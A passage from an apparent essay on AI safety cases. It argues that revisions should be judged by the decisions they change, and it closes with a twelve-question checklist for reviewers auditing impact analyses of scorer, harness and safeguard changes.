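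They are right about the purpose, but a developer who agrees with them can still produce a safety case that nobody uses. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases", but a new name would not have made anyone examine the Nimrod's hot pipes more carefully. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities considered risk cases and rejected them.

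A more practical answer is to judge revisions by the decisions they change. The two-page record for the scoring bug includes decisions to restrict access to M, run a new test and reopen a question about the safeguards. If a developer replaced its scorer, harness and filter over a year and recorded nothing but "no impact", either the changes were unusually harmless or the analysis was a formality. A reviewer can find out which by redoing a few of the analyses.

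The objection applies most strongly to fixed schedules, because they require a report even when nothing has happened. But they can still catch changes that nobody noticed. A short check of the assumptions and of known errors in the evidence every six months would do this better than rewriting the report, and it should include models that have not changed.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer who has to judge whether an impact analysis was done properly can work through these questions.

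1. Does the record identify the exact version that was wrong, and when people began to rely on it? The date of discovery is not enough.
2. Did the engineer look for other results with the same fault? Repeat the search for one shared tool and compare the answers.
3. Do the "no impact" decisions have reasons that someone else can check? Choose three and try to prove them wrong. "It is in a different branch" is not a reason.
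4. Did the engineer look beyond the diagram, at the written report, reports on later models, and doubts that someone accepted because of the old result?
5. Did anyone compare the new evidence with the version that reviewers first approved, as well as with the latest one?
6. If the developer repeated a test, did it set the number of attempts and the pass mark in advance, and report every run?
7. If the developer weakened a claim, does the claim above it still follow?
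8. Did the engineer trace the repair as a change in its own right?
9. If the repair restricts how people may use the system, does the restriction work? Try to get access from an account that should not have it.
10. Who allowed the system to continue operating, on what conditions and until what date? Could that person have refused without damaging their own career?
11. Have the people who made decisions using the old result received the correction, and have they reconsidered those decisions?
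12. Would the original analysis pass review today? If not, stop tracing changes through it and go back to the hazards.
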